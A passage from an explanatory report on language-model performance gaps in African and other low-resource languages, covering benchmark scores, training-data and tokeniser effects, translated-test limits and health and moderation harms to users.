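| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3% | 62.1% | 26.1% | 6.1% | 26.9% | 27.3% |
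| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 83.5% | 28.8% | 27.4% | 30.0% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 86.5% | 75.4% | 71.4% | 70.0% | 65.8% |

Most ARC-Easy questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right, and GPT-4 did little better than that in four of the five languages. GPT-4o did far better but was still 29 points behind English in Yoruba. By 2026, GPT-5.4 was 9.5 points behind in Yoruba on Global MMLU, which has harder questions. The two gaps are not strictly comparable, but the difference between them is so large that the gap has almost certainly narrowed. Global MMLU does not include Northern Sotho, so the same comparison cannot be made for that language.

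Anthropic's own figures allow a closer comparison, because they come from the same professionally translated MMLU questions. An older version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page, covers models from 2024, and a newer version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* covers models from 2025. Scores are percentages of the same model's English score:

| Language | Sonnet 3.5 v2 (2024) | Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Haiku 3.5 (2024) | Haiku 4.5 (2025) |
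|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 96.9% | 98.2% | 94.6% | 96.4% |
| Hindi | 89.3% | 96.7% | 80.1% | 92.4% |
| Bengali | 85.9% | 95.4% | 72.9% | 90.4% |
| Swahili | 83.9% | 91.1% | 64.7% | 78.3% |
| Yoruba | 64.9% | 79.7% | 46.1% | 52.7% |

Hindi and Bengali have nearly caught up with the European languages. In Yoruba, the larger model closed more than a third of its gap with English, but Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, closed only about an eighth. If Haiku 4.5 answered 85% of the English questions correctly, for instance, it would answer 45% of those in Yoruba. People and organisations with little money are likely to choose a cheap model, so progress in the most expensive models may take time to reach them.

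Part of the improvement comes from the 2025 models working through each question at length before answering, which the 2024 models in the table did not do. Still, the larger models continued to improve. On Global MMLU in 2026, the Yoruba score was 91% of the English score for Opus 4.8 and 94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### How the training data causes the gap

During training, a model adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its average error in predicting the next token. If *w* is a language's share of the training tokens and *L* is the model's average error in that language, training reduces

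total error = *w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂ + *w*₃*L*₃ + …

Training minimizes an average error weighted by the amount of text in each language, and this weighting is usually even more unequal than one based on numbers of speakers. Suppose a developer samples languages in proportion to their share of Common Crawl, 41% for English and 0.003% for Kinyarwanda, and the error per token is the same in both. Halving the error in Kinyarwanda would reduce the total by as much as reducing the error in English by less than 0.004%. Training therefore does very little to correct mistakes in Kinyarwanda unless the developer samples it more heavily. Even heavier sampling helps little if most of the pages are mislabeled, as in FineWeb2's Moroccan Arabic data.

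Languages also share a model's limited number of parameters. Adding a language can help related ones at first, but with enough languages, a model of fixed size gets worse at many of them, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. A larger model has more capacity for each language. This fits the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which is less than 2 percentage points in Spanish but 27 in Yoruba. However, the two models may also have been trained on different text, since Anthropic does not publish the exact make-up of its training data.

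The subject matter of the text limits what a model can learn from it. A model can learn grammar and thousands of common words from a corpus that is mostly scripture, but such a corpus has few examples of how people describe a fever, complain about a landlord or ask for a refund.

### What carries over from other languages

A model can use facts it learned in one language to answer questions in another. MMLU covers subjects in science, the humanities and the social sciences, including US law. There is probably very little Igbo text on most of these subjects, yet Opus 4.8 answers 83% of the Igbo questions correctly. It must be applying facts it learned mainly in English and other well-resourced languages.

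The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* reports that Gemini 2.0 identified the topics of texts in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic about as well as in English. Yet Common Crawl has roughly 14,000 English pages for each one in Kinyarwanda.

This transfer seems to help models understand a language more than it helps them write it. A model can recognise that a text is about football by connecting only a few words to what it has already learned, but writing a match report in Zulu requires the right prefixes, word order and idioms, which it can learn only from Zulu or a close relative. This would explain why translating into African languages was the hardest task in AfroBench-Lite.

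A model needs less knowledge of the smaller language to translate from it into English. *From LLM to NMT* (2024) reports that earlier language models lagged behind specialised translation systems in low-resource languages. It finds that Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, beat strong systems such as Google Translate on a quarter of the language pairs tested when translating into English. Some of those pairs involved languages with very little data.

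Local knowledge is also less likely to carry over, because English text may not contain it. Opus 4.8 averaged 87.6% on INCLUDE, whose questions come from regional exams, compared with 90.4% on Global MMLU. Mythos 5 scored 90.5% and 93.2%, almost the same difference. But the two tests have different questions and cover different languages, so the INCLUDE questions may just be harder.

### How well data quantity predicts performance

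The amount of text in a language is a useful but imperfect guide to how well models handle it. In the 2021 audit, languages with more data tended to have better translation scores. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* compared how much text FineWeb2 contains in African languages with how well models perform in those languages relative to English. It links the performance differences to both the available resources and how well tests represent each language.

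More text seems to bring smaller gains once a language has a moderate amount. Common Crawl has more than 800 times as many pages in English as in Tamil, though it probably undercounts Tamil, yet Sonnet 4.6 scored only 2.9 points lower in Tamil than in English on MILU. The high- and mid-resource language groups also scored nearly the same on Global MMLU.

Models can differ widely in the same language even though every developer can crawl the same public pages, so the amount of public text cannot explain the difference. In the Opus 4.8 card, Sonnet 4.6 scores 71.9% in Igbo and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 89.3%, a gap of more than 17 points, compared with only 2.5 points in English. The Igbo gap could come from model size, private data, heavier sampling of Igbo or later training. Whatever the cause, Igbo speakers can get much better results without more Igbo text first appearing on the web.

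Some of the difference may come from how long each model reasons before answering. In its own system card, Sonnet 4.6 scored 76.7% in Igbo, nearly 5 points higher than in the Opus 4.8 card, but its English score was only 1.1 points higher. Anthropic ran the earlier test at maximum effort and may have used a lower setting in the later one. According to the Sonnet card, maximum effort with reasoning raised the Global MMLU score by about 7 points compared with no reasoning. Longer reasoning uses more tokens, so narrowing the accuracy gap this way can cost more.

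A shortage of post-training data is another likely cause. After training a model on web text, developers train it further on example answers and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions. Many languages have few such examples apart from machine translations. GPT-3.5's score of 6.1% in Amharic looks partly like a failure of post-training. Random guessing would have scored four times as high, so GPT-3.5 probably often failed to give a usable answer.

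### More tokens for the same sentence

A tokeniser splits text into tokens before a model processes it. It uses a fixed list of words and word pieces, which its developers derive from a large sample of text. Common English words get a token each because they are frequent in that sample. The tokeniser may split an Amharic word into many pieces, sometimes smaller than a single letter. Companies generally charge for models by the token, so an Amharic speaker pays more for the same content.

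*The African Language Tax* (2026) measured this extra cost for 20 African languages with 11 tokenisers. It compared translations of the same sentences, so differences in content could not affect the result. Every African language needed more tokens than English with every tokeniser. With GPT-5's tokeniser, the median language needed 1.88 times as many, Amharic 7.4 times and N'Ko, a West African language with its own script, 8.92 times. The table applies these ratios to a job that costs $100 in English, assuming that both the request and the answer are in the language:

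| Language | Cost of the job | Text that fits into the model at once, compared with English |
|---|---|---|
| English | $100 | 100% |
| Median African language | $188 | 53% |
| Amharic | $740 | 14% |
| N'Ko | $892 | 11% |

The last column matters because a model can process only a limited number of tokens at a time, known as its context window. If a 300-page English manual just fits, only about 40 pages of its Amharic translation will. Answers in Amharic also take longer because the model produces them one token at a time.

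*The African Language Tax* found almost identical ratios on a second collection of text, SIB-200, with a correlation of 0.9998. But SIB-200 takes its sentences from FLORES, the study's main collection, so this is weaker confirmation than a match on independent text would be. The ratios could differ for chat messages or medical notes.

Amharic text is very expensive to process because its words are split into many pieces, but GPT-5.4 still scored 89.1% in Amharic on Global MMLU, 4.2 points below English and well above its Yoruba score. Splitting words this way therefore does not prevent a model from understanding a language well enough to answer such questions, although it may make learning less efficient.

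Extra tokens also make some corpora look larger than they are. With GPT-5's tokeniser, a billion tokens of Amharic hold about as much content as 135 million tokens of English. A developer who samples languages by token count may therefore give Amharic less training than intended.

Better tokenisers can reduce the penalty. The best one in the study, from Google's Gemma 4, used an average of 2.38 times as many tokens for the African languages as for English, compared with 3.31 times for an older OpenAI tokeniser. Developers could reduce the penalty further by including more African-language text in the sample used to build the list, but a list of fixed length would then have less room for pieces from other languages.

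### What translated tests miss

Most of the accuracy figures above come from English questions translated by people or programs. *LAG-MMLU* (2025), which tested models in Latvian and Giriama, a Kenyan language, warns that translation adds errors and bias and leaves out regional knowledge. A model that can answer questions about American law but not Kenyan land law may be of little use to a Giriama speaker.

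Translation errors can make a model look worse than it is. Suppose a model would answer 92.9% of the questions correctly in any language, but mistranslations make 5% of the Igbo questions impossible to understand, and it guesses on those. The mistranslations alone would lower its Igbo score to 89.5%, a gap of 3.4 points.

Mistranslated questions probably don't explain all of Opus 4.8's ten-point gap between English and Igbo. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same questions and scored only 5.0 points lower in Igbo than in English. If the mistranslations affect both models about equally, they account for at most half of Opus 4.8's gap.

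Multiple-choice tests can also make a model look better than it is. A model may choose the right option in Yoruba but write unnatural or ungrammatical Yoruba when it explains its answer. Anthropic acknowledges that its three multilingual tests may not measure fluency, grammar or cultural awareness. Anthropic also left out the small share of responses that its software could not read. If these were more common in lower-resourced languages, the published gaps between languages are too small.

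Many languages have no test, so developers may never see how badly a model performs in them. Even for larger languages, detailed reporting is recent. Anthropic's system cards first included the gap between English and low-resource languages with Sonnet 4.6, in 2026. A developer who tracks only the average score across languages could release a model without noticing that it has become worse in Igbo.

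### Harm to users

The Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026) argues that AI could help health workers who have to make decisions without a doctor nearby, but also warns of the risks. According to Associated Press' *Gates Foundation aims to make AI accessible to more languages* (2026), the report describes a pregnant woman in Malawi who says that her water has broken. A model trained on unrepresentative data could translate her words literally as "thrown away water", and a nurse who reads only the English might not realise that she is in labour.

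This error is plausible, but it is not a documented case. A model can process each word in the phrase correctly without having been trained on examples of midwives and patients using it. A good score on Global MMLU would not rule out the mistake, because the benchmark's questions were written in English and then translated. They test how well a model interprets translated English, not the expressions that Malawians use among themselves.

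Models can give worse health advice in lower-resourced languages. Chair (2026) writes in *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI* that some drops in accuracy between English and African languages are large enough to raise questions about safety. The article responds to a March 2026 report in *The Economist* on research by Tuka Alhanai and Mohammad Ghassemi, who compared models across languages. HIFA's *Top AI models underperform in languages other than English* (2026), a summary of that report, highlights the point that the people who could benefit most from these tools are the least able to use them. A person with no doctor nearby has more to gain from a chatbot's advice but is less likely to have someone correct it.

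Models' safeguards can also be less reliable in some languages. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) calls for more funding and computing power for multilingual safety research.

Companies use both AI and human reviewers to find harmful posts, and there is direct testimony of failures in this process. *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (Chamisa, 2026) describes the work of Bereket Tsegay, who reviewed TikTok videos in Kenya. Tsegay spoke Amharic, but his queue included videos in Kikuyu, Dinka and dozens of other languages he did not understand. He usually left a video up if the images looked harmless and nobody had reported it. A spoken threat in one of those languages could therefore get past both the software and the reviewer meant to catch its mistakes.
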